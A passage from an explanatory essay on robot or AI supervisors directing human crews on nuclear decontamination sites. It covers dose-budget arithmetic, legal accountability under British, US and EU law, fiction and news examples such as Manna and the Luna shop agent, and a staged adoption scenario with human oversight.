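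The calculation also assumes a constant dose rate. If the rate doubled at minute 10, as in the original example, even an immediate exit would bring the dose to 0.53 millisieverts, slightly over budget. To allow for a doubling at any moment, the worker would have to start leaving by minute 9 instead of minute 12. The robot would then have to call by minute 6, given the original 3 minutes for waiting and takeover. With less time at the wall per entry, the same job would take more entries, each adding 3 minutes of dose on the way out.

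## Who is accountable under the law

If a robot supervisor calls its overseer too late and a worker receives too much radiation, somebody has to explain what happened, pay any compensation and perhaps face prosecution. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for a machine's decision. The law in Britain, the United States and the European Union reduces that doubt by placing most duties on the employer, whether a person or a robot gives the orders. It does less to protect the human overseer from blame for a system that other people designed.

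### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

A machine's maker or operator is usually held responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict how such a machine will behave, neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a gap that widens as people become less able to control the machine or step in.

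Many robot supervisors would not create a gap in accountability. A robot that divides each worker's dose budget by the dose rate follows a rule its designers wrote, so they are responsible for any mistake in the rule. The argument for a gap is stronger when a robot has learned from past jobs whom to send where, and one day sends someone for reasons nobody could have predicted.

Even then, people chose to put a machine of that kind in charge. An employer has to dry a wet floor even though they cannot predict which worker will slip. Similarly, an employer who knows that a learned system will sometimes be wrong has a reason to check its orders, even without knowing which one will be wrong. This argument strongly supports the duties to prevent harm, explain it and pay for it, but it is a weaker basis for blame. If the employer tested the robot thoroughly and gave every worker an independent alarm,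 and the robot still failed in a new way, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true of some accidents without AI, and the law can still compensate the victim.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had nearly the opposite worry, that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry). This can happen by accident or by intention. Naughton, in a newspaper column, lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447 among Elish's examples. The copilots took over an aircraft whose speed readings had failed, so a list of their errors could easily draw attention away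 from the cockpit's design.

Elish chose high-profile accidents, which can show how operators come to be blamed but not how often they are blamed unfairly. Still, a human overseer who is formally in charge and named in the log, but has too little time to step in, would be an obvious candidate for unfair blame.

### Britain: the employer's duty

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to other people whom their work may endanger, such as a contractor's staff. In practice, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Breaking either duty is a crime, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

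That burden of proof partly reverses Matthias's argument that unpredictability excuses the operator. Under the Act, an employer who cannot explain why its robot sent someone into a room will struggle to prove that it took every reasonable precaution.

An employer also cannot discharge the duty by delegating it. In 1995 the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction of British Steel after a subcontractor's worker died while moving a steel platform. The company had argued that its senior managers did enough by leaving supervision to a competent engineer. But in a 1998 case about gas fitters, the same court held that one careless act by an employee does not rule out the defence that the employer had done all that was reasonable.

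An employer who compared a robot's bad order with that careless act would seem to have a weak argument. The robot is the employer's own equipment, and a fault in its software is likely to recur whenever the same conditions do, so the mistake is hard to call isolated. But both cases concerned people, and no well-known decision deals with a machine that directed a crew.

### Could a machine be the radiation protection supervisor?

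*The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* require employers to write local rules for areas where exposure to radiation could be significant. For any area with such rules, the employer must appoint one or more "suitable" radiation protection supervisors, name them in the rules and give them the means to do the job. The supervisors help make sure that people follow the regulations. A supervisor may also be the foreman who plans the work, but need not be.

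The regulations do not expressly require the supervisor to be human. An earlier version required the names of the "individuals" appointed, and the present text drops that word, though nothing suggests that the drafters were thinking of machines. The suitability requirements are a bigger obstacle to appointing a machine. According to the Society of Radiographers' *Ionising Radiations Regulations (IRR) 2017*, the supervisor must understand the requirements and have enough authority with the people doing the work. *IRR17 (18)*, from the radiation safety consultancy Ionactive, adds that someone who has taken a training course is not a supervisor until the employer appoints them in writing.

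A robot might meet the test of authority, since laboratory participants often did what robots told them. It is much harder to argue that software "understands" the local rules in the sense the test intends. An employer that appointed a robot would take a large legal risk for little gain, because it could instead appoint a person and have the robot assist. Either way, Ionactive points out that the appointment does not replace the employer's general responsibility.

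Nuclear sites face a stricter rule. Each site licence requires operations that may affect safety to take place only under the control and supervision of "suitably qualified and experienced persons" whom the licensee has appointed. A robot has no qualifications or experience in the ordinary sense and is not a person in law. It could advise or relay orders under such a person, but the more it decided alone, the harder it would be for the licensee to show that the person was really in control.

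### Competent persons and site supervisors in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses a similar idea. OSHA's *Competent Person* defines a competent person as someone who both can identify existing and predictable hazards and has authorization to correct them promptly. OSHA (1992) gave the same definition to a mining consultancy that had asked about construction work.

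Of all these posts, this is the one a machine comes closest to being able to fill. A robot with good sensors can identify some hazards, and an employer can authorize it to stop the work. But it would have to identify predictable hazards in general, including a frayed sling or an exhausted colleague, not only those its sensors can detect. The wording also refers to a person, and the federal statute behind these rules defines persons as individuals, companies and other organised groups, which leaves out machines. The NC Department of Labor's *Competent person* defines two related terms that also describe people: a "qualified" person has shown the ability to solve problems in the subject, often through a degree or long experience, and an "authorized" person is one the employer has assigned to a duty or place.

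OSHA's separate standard for hazardous waste clean-up, *§1910.120 Hazardous Waste*, requires a safety programme that sets out a chain of command with at least two supervisory posts. A general supervisor has "the responsibility and authority to direct all hazardous waste operations". A site safety and health supervisor develops and carries out the safety plan and verifies that people comply with it.

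The standard does not expressly exclude a machine from either post, but the surrounding text suggests that both are meant for people. *Hazardous Waste Operations and Emergency Response*, guidance on the standard, says the work plan should name the person who supervises all the operations. The American Teamsters union's *Hazardous Waste Operations and Emergency Response* describes 40 hours of instruction for workers on these sites, followed by three days in the field under a trained, experienced supervisor. The standard requires at least eight more hours of training for supervisors. A robot cannot attend the course, and the standard does not say that testing its software would be equivalent.

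A robot could still do most of the general supervisor's work while a trained person held the post. The standard does little to prevent an employer from appointing someone who signs the plan and approves whatever the robot proposes. It requires a person with authority but does not specify how much time that person must have to exercise it.

State legislatures have looked more directly at software that manages people. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it that October. Narrower measures have become law. California in 2021 and New York in 2022 made large warehouse employers disclose their quotas and banned quotas that leave no time for breaks or using the toilet. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use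 AI in ways that discriminate. None of these measures deals with software that orders a worker into a dangerous place.

### Europe's rules for software that manages work

The European Union's AI Act is the closest of these laws to the idea of a robot supervisor. It puts the heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, and one category covers the management of workers. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system belongs in it if its intended use is any of the following:

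- to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, or promotion or dismissal
- to allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics
- to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour

A robot that recorded how quickly each worker obeyed and reported the slow ones would clearly fall under the last of these. A robot that only assigned rooms by remaining dose budget is harder to classify, because a dose already received is a fact about an individual but not obviously a behaviour, a trait or a characteristic. The robot's maker might also claim the exception for narrow procedural tasks, which the draft applies to software that merely arranges job interviews. That argument looks weak for a robot whose schedule determines who receives more radiation.

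Under the draft, "decisions" include cases in which a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output, so a site could not escape the category by having a foreman relay the robot's orders. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the guidelines, human involvement does not remove high-risk status, and regulators would assess linked systems as a whole if together they influence a decision about a person. A company therefore could not split its robot supervisor into a sensor program, a scheduler and a voice and claim that no part manages anyone. The Commission was taking comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), and guidelines do not bind the courts.

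The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and an organisation that uses it at work its deployer. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, manage the input data they control, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives about it. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires them to assign oversight to "natural persons" (human beings) with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A second robot could therefore help to watch the robot supervisor but could not be its overseer.

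*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what they may decide, what should trigger an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Such a record would help both overseers and inspectors. If it showed one person watching six crews, the employer would struggle to claim that it had provided the necessary support.

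An employer also becomes a provider, and takes on the developer's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary program for a high-risk use. A site that bought a general-purpose AI model and used it to direct a crew might become a provider without realizing it.

### When the European rules start

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

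| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| National laws under the Platform Work Directive | 2 December 2026 |

The delay may last longer for some sites. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly. One sale before that date exempts later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A robot supervisor that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach new sites for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

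A robot is also a machine, and the same amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, since the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation warns that the move could weaken the safeguards and says responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology.

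The unions are right that nobody knows what the new requirements will contain. Their complaint about the two-year gap is weaker, because under the new timetable the AI Act's duties for products would not have started before August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation also already requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep within their defined task and space, and to allow the recording of data on safety decisions.

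The move probably does not exempt robot supervisors from the rules on managing workers. It concerns AI that is high-risk because it is a product or part of one, whereas software that evaluates workers is high-risk because of its use. A single robot could therefore fall under the Machinery Regulation for its emergency stop and the AI Act for its assessment of the crew. This is an inference from the text, and the guidelines may settle it differently.

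The Platform Work Directive may offer the most direct protection for workers managed by software. Companies may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. But the directive applies to digital labour platforms, which use a website or app to organise paid work, such as food delivery, at customers' request. A decontamination contractor with its own crew would almost never qualify as one.

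### A worker sent in on an old survey

Suppose a contractor's employee is stripping a wall on a licensed nuclear site in Britain. The last survey, two weeks old, measured 2 millisieverts an hour, so a robot supervisor allows the worker, who has a dose budget of 0.5 millisieverts, 15 minutes in the room. Since that survey, another crew has cut into the wall and exposed a layer that raises the rate to 8 millisieverts an hour. The robot checks that a survey exists, but not whether later work has made it invalid. The overseer, who is watching three crews, sees a green mark beside the room. The worker's dosemeter has no alarm, and the worker receives 2 millisieverts, four times the budget.

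The dose is still only a tenth of the British annual limit of 20 millisieverts for adult employees. No one has broken the limit, and nobody could reliably link an illness years later to this one entry. Any offence would be in how the organisations ran the work.

**The employer.** The contractor has the weakest position. The radiation regulations require employers to assess the risk beforehand and restrict exposure as far as is reasonably practicable. The official code of practice, *Work with ionising radiation* (2018), also covers the duty to monitor designated areas. Those duties are settled and apply whoever gave the order. An alarm would have sounded in under four minutes and costs little compared with the risk, so the contractor could hardly prove that providing one was impracticable. A court would probably not accept "the robot decided" as a defence, though this is an inference.

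**The site licensee** owes a duty to the contractor's staff as well as its own, and the two employers have to cooperate. If the licensee knew about the cutting and did not tell the contractor, it shares responsibility for the failure. It would also have to show that a qualified person was supervising the operation. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the licensee alone is liable for injury from the radioactive properties of nuclear material on its site, without proof of fault. The worker still has to prove that the radiation caused the injury, which would be close to impossible after a dose of 2 millisieverts.

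**The manufacturer**

The 1974 Act requires those who design, make or supply equipment for work to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe to use, and to provide information on using it safely. The contractor bears more of the fault if the manual included an instruction to enter a new survey after any cutting. If the robot displayed a green mark for any survey, however old, and the manual did not mention this, more of the fault lies with the manufacturer. A court would have to judge how to divide it.

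**The AI developer.** The Act covers machinery and its components, but it is unclear whether scheduling software sold on its own by a separate company counts as a component. Much may depend on the contract between the developer and the manufacturer. The European Union's new product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

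**The human overseer**, like any employee, must take reasonable care for themselves and for others. An overseer who knew about the cutting and ignored it could be at fault, but one who had three crews to watch and saw only a green mark had no reason to intervene. The moral crumple zone becomes a practical danger here, because investigators who ask who approved the entry will find the overseer's name first. They should also ask who decided that the screen would show a green mark instead of the survey's date.

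The worker has the same duty of care, but obeying a normal order in a room with no visible danger is not careless. If the worker had doubted the survey and refused to enter, British employment law would have protected them from punishment if they reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent. Proving that belief may be harder when the robot's log shows a valid survey.

These are the records that each of them would need:

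| Party | Records |
|---|---|
| Employer | The risk assessment, the dated survey, the reason for still relying on it, and the worker's training and dose |
| Site licensee | Who it appointed to supervise, what other crews did in the room, and when it told the contractor |
| Manufacturer | Safety tests, the instructions on renewing surveys, and reports of similar faults elsewhere |
| AI developer | The software version, the data it received, its known limits and the warnings it passed on |
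| Human overseer | What the screen showed and when, the number of crews, and any earlier complaint about workload |
| Worker | The order as given, times of entry and exit, the dosemeter reading, and any question or refusal |

The overseer and the worker have the most to fear from unfair blame, but most of the evidence they need is in systems that the employer or manufacturer runs. A site could give both of them, or a union representative, the right to a copy of the log, including the record of each handover, after any incident.

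In the United States, OSHA could penalise the employer for a similar entry at a hazardous-waste site but cannot fine the worker. OSHA's *Hazardous Waste Operations and Emergency Response (HAZWOPER)* requires employers to evaluate a new site before anyone enters, and the full standard requires new monitoring when conditions or operations change. State compensation schemes generally pay injured workers without proof of fault but stop them from suing their employer. A worker who wanted more compensation would probably sue the manufacturer, whose test records would then matter most.

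In the European Union, using an old survey could also breach the AI Act once its duties apply, because the survey is input data that the deployer controls. The European six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for such cases, because radiation can cause cancer decades later. Britain requires employers to keep the dose records of their more heavily exposed workers for at least 30 years. If a company deleted the robot's log after six months, the worker would still have proof of the dose but not of the order that led to it.

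## Scenarios of robots in charge of hazardous sites

No nuclear site is known to have put a robot in charge of a crew, so nobody can yet study one at work. A few writers have described how machines might come to direct people. Their scenarios are useful as arguments if the assumptions are stated clearly enough to check, for example that software can explain a job well enough for anyone to do it, or that machines will be able to plan work before they can do it with their hands.

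### Orders through a headset

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) is a story set in a chain of fast-food restaurants. Its "robot" is an ordinary PC running software that gives each worker one small step at a time through a headset. A worker sent to clean the toilets puts out the warning cone, says "OK" and hears the next step. The software may then send a colleague to inspect the result. Performance nearly doubles, and the chain cuts more than 3,000 people, mostly managers, while the manual workers keep their jobs. Later versions of the software time each task, dismiss people for lateness and share their records with other employers, so people who lose one job can hardly get another. By then, people also wear the headsets on construction sites and in hospitals.

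Several of these parts now exist, mostly in separate systems. Burger King is testing headsets with an AI voice in 500 American restaurants, according to *Burger King tests AI headsets that will know if employees say 'welcome'* (Durbin, 2026). Workers can ask it for recipes, but when a customer reports a messy bathroom, the alert goes to a human manager. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an app that scores the trips of many Domino's delivery drivers out of 100. Scores below 85 bring a reprimand, and too many low scores can lock a driver out, which amounts to dismissal. Amazon's warehouses come closer to the story, since software there both assigns the next task and flags the slowest workers, but none of these cases includes a shared blacklist.

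The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two people and once got the staff schedule wrong, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had earlier lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The lab's staff had told Luna to look for the policy and reconsider the worker's case, and they reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. When another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna logged "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

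The gift shop's AI manager was lax, unlike the one Brain imagined, which overlooks nothing. One shop is weak evidence, but the lab's co-founder considers AI agents' failure to act without a prompt a persistent weakness. A robot supervisor that lost track of a hold point in the same way would let its crew keep working past it. A simple timer should therefore trigger the call to the human overseer, so that the call does not depend on an agent deciding to make it.

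### Why people might work under AI before robots replace them

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give economic reasons to expect a period when AI directs human workers. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work because thinking tasks are less varied, at least in key fields such as AI research, people leave far more records of how they do them, and software avoids the frictions of the physical world. For a time, AI would plan better than any manager, but robots still could not replace people in physical work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time and adjust the plan for everyone. As robots improved, people would keep only the tasks where they had a strong comparative advantage, and eventually none.

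Three factors make up the estimated gain in physical output:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into manual work |

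The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. A forum version of their paper, *The industrial explosion*, says this could happen within a few years. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

Only the first two factors raise output per worker, to about six times the present level. They may overlap, because top firms may do well partly by employing better workers. The first also depends on instructions being able to close most of the gap between average and excellent workers. Instructions can help a worker choose which panel to strip first, but they don't provide a steady hand or the stamina to work in a protective suit.

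On a contaminated site, faster work would also reduce workers' exposure to radiation. In the earlier example, a worker receiving 2 millisieverts an hour could spend 12 minutes at the wall and 3 minutes getting out. A job that needs an hour at the wall takes five such entries, for a total dose of 2.5 millisieverts. Working twice as fast cuts this to three entries and 1.3 millisieverts. That is a good reason to let software direct the work, although, judging by Amazon's records, hurrying people can injure them. Davidson and Hadshar note that higher productivity might mean less freedom. In a contaminated room, that freedom includes stopping to look at something odd, which is also a safety measure.

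In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives reasons to think the period could be short. An AI that can do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a robot. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines under competent control can do skilled work. Robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock and replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

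Even so, Binder expects factories to take a few years to go from almost no such robots to tens of millions, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. People would stay in manual work because robots were scarce, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect them to stay because robots are clumsy. Scarcity would preserve fewer jobs on nuclear sites than elsewhere, because employers there have reason to pay more for the first robots to keep people out of radiation.

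### A decontamination scenario in four steps

In this invented scenario, a contractor has to decontaminate 40 rooms in a closed nuclear plant and gives a robot more authority in stages. Only the first stage resembles current practice, and a site could stop after any stage.

In the first step, the robot surveys the site. Sellafield already has an incentive to use robots this way. *Hyundai-raised robot dog to spot-check U.K. nuclear facilities* (Chea, 2026) reports that Spot can stay in hazardous areas for long periods. ZDNet Korea's *현대차 로봇개 스팟, 영국 핵시설 해체 현장 '특급 도우미'* adds that the company credits Spot with reducing waste from protective clothing and speeding up decisions.

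Before relying on the robot's surveys, the contractor would need to know how often it misses contamination. A technician and the robot could survey the same rooms, including some spots of known contamination, without seeing each other's results. If the robot found all of 60 such spots, the contractor could rule out only miss rates of one in 20 or higher with about 95 per cent confidence, because a robot that missed one in 20 would find them all about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of one in 100 with the same confidence would take about 300 spots. Sellafield Ltd ran its swabbing trial in an area containing radioactive material, but the trial used one sample of chalk. Technicians could lose their knowledge of where contamination collects, which they gain from taking swabs and not from reading maps.

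**In step 2, the robot schedules the work.** Software can balance dozens of dose budgets faster than a foreman can, and it already has the survey. People still do this planning. *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes a new facility in West Cumbria where nuclear specialists plan such work.

For several months, the software should draw up a plan every day while the crew follows the foreman's. The contractor would estimate which plan would give the crew a lower dose and count how often the foreman had information the software lacked. The contractor should also slip in outdated surveys to see whether the software rejects them, and check in autumn that a rule entered in spring still applies, given what happened with Luna's attendance policy. The foreman gradually loses the ability to build a plan from scratch, a skill the job will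 require when the software fails.

In step 3, the robot supervisor instructs a mixed crew of one robot, which strips the open wall, and two workers, who clean behind the pipes. If the dose rate jumps, the supervisor can stop the machine and order the workers out in the same second, and one foreman can cover several rooms. The evidence should come from drills in an uncontaminated mock-up that include some deliberately wrong orders. The contractor would count the right orders that workers ignored and the wrong ones they obeyed, and measure how quickly the overseer takes over after a failure.

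Manna's way of giving orders would work badly in such drills. A worker who hears only one step at a time cannot easily tell a wrong step from an unusual one, and answering "OK" does not show that the worker has understood. The crew should therefore learn the whole plan before going in. Taking orders this way also erodes workers' own judgement. Brain's narrator describes having to "turn your brain back on" after each shift. That is fiction, but Bainbridge's reasoning about plant operators suggests a similar effect.

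**Step 4: the robot authorises entry.** By this stage, waiting for a person to approve the permit may be the slowest part of the job, perhaps with a crew already in suits. But a mistaken approval can expose everyone who goes in to the hazard. Such mistakes should be rare, so measuring how often they happen takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is wrong, the contractor would need about 3,000 correct approvals in a row. At ten entries a day, 250 days a year, that takes over a year. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong takes about 12 years, and a major software update could undermine the earlier results.

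People would still have to judge every entry independently during the test, so there would be no saving until it ended. On a licensed British site, a qualified person would also have to stay in control after the test. Someone who agrees with the machine for years gets little practice at refusing permits, so that skill decays.

The losses also build on one another. An overseer needs to understand surveys, schedules and the crew to judge whether an entry is safe. If the technicians have spent five years reading the robot's maps, their agreement with the robot is no longer strong evidence that either is right. The contractor should collect the evidence for each step while its staff can still do the work unaided, and keep some of them working that way.

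### Would anyone still need to go in?

The strongest objection to this scenario is that a robot able to supervise dangerous work should be able to do the work itself. Sites buy robots to keep people out of danger, so it would be perverse to develop a very capable one and then have it send people in.

Supervising work and doing it draw on different abilities, and machines have acquired them unevenly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. According to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine models earned full marks for getting through a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes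 in a rack in 90 trials. When they moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without gripping it.

In the story's third chapter, Brain guessed the opposite order, treating good robot hands as easy and vision as the obstacle. Software directs people for about a decade, until a cheap vision module arrives. About two years later, the chain is demonstrating a restaurant without workers.

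The simulation probably exaggerates the difficulty robots have using their hands. The models wrote code for a robot with three-fingered hands, while Binder points out that systems trained on recordings of people operating robots can already fold laundry. But nuclear work has its own difficulties. Varun Kumar, the engineer on the Oldbury trials, told Tomorrow's World Today that "precision control and risk management are blockers" for robotic arms in decommissioning.

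Hands are also improving quickly. 곽 (2026), in *휴머노이드, 춤 추는 시대 끝났다…‘몸체 100배 난도’ 글로벌 손의 전쟁*, reports that the Chinese company Unitree halved the weight of its hand in about 18 months. 中村 (2026), in *現実世界と向き合うための「手」に注目するロボット企業たち*, describes a hand from 1X with 25 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), compared with about 27 in a human hand. Control is harder and needs a great deal of data on movement and touch. Better control software can help without a better model. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, robot arms stood three bottles upright in five out of ten attempts with the original software and in all ten with the improved version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

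Such figures don't show when the dexterity gap will close, but hazardous sites will lag behind the laboratory. Spot took about three years to go from its first trial at Sellafield to real inspections in highly radioactive areas, and it mostly looks and measures. If a good enough robotic hand existed in 2027 and took as long to deploy, people would still be doing some of the delicate work until about 2030. This is a guess based on one robot at one site, and a robot that handles waste might well take longer. Three years is still much less than the 12 years of approvals in step 4, so robots might replace the crew before the contractor could show that a robot was fit to send people in.

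Robots would take over the work task by task. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. But a contractor with a fixed job of 40 rooms has no reason to expand production, so its human work would shrink to a twentieth instead. The remaining jobs would be the awkward ones, such as freeing a jammed robot or reaching behind a collapsed duct. The robot supervisor would have few records of such jobs to learn from, and the workers would be out of practice. An experienced human supervisor should therefore keep authority over these jobs, even if the robot runs everything else.

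### A supervisor without a body

The objection assumes that the supervisor is a machine that could pick up a tool. Manna was a PC and Luna has no body, and a site could likewise run its supervisor on a server connected to fixed sensors, headsets and dosemeters. Such a supervisor could plan the work excellently even if no robot on site could do it. It might also arrive sooner, because it does not depend on better robotic legs or hands.

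Software directing a decontamination crew would depend heavily on workers' reports. Manna has workers count rolls of tape and look for spills. The crew would likewise have to report what lies behind a pipe, and a worker in a hurry might give the expected answer. One server could also direct several crews, so a single fault could leave all of them without orders at once, and the overseer would have far too many workers to direct.

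Workers can see when a robot has broken down in a corridor, but when a server running the supervisor fails, their headsets may go quiet, and they cannot tell whether the software has stopped or has no message to send. The headsets could play a soft tone every ten seconds for as long as the supervisor was running and receiving fresh readings. After two missed tones, the crew would call the overseer on a separate channel and start for the exit.
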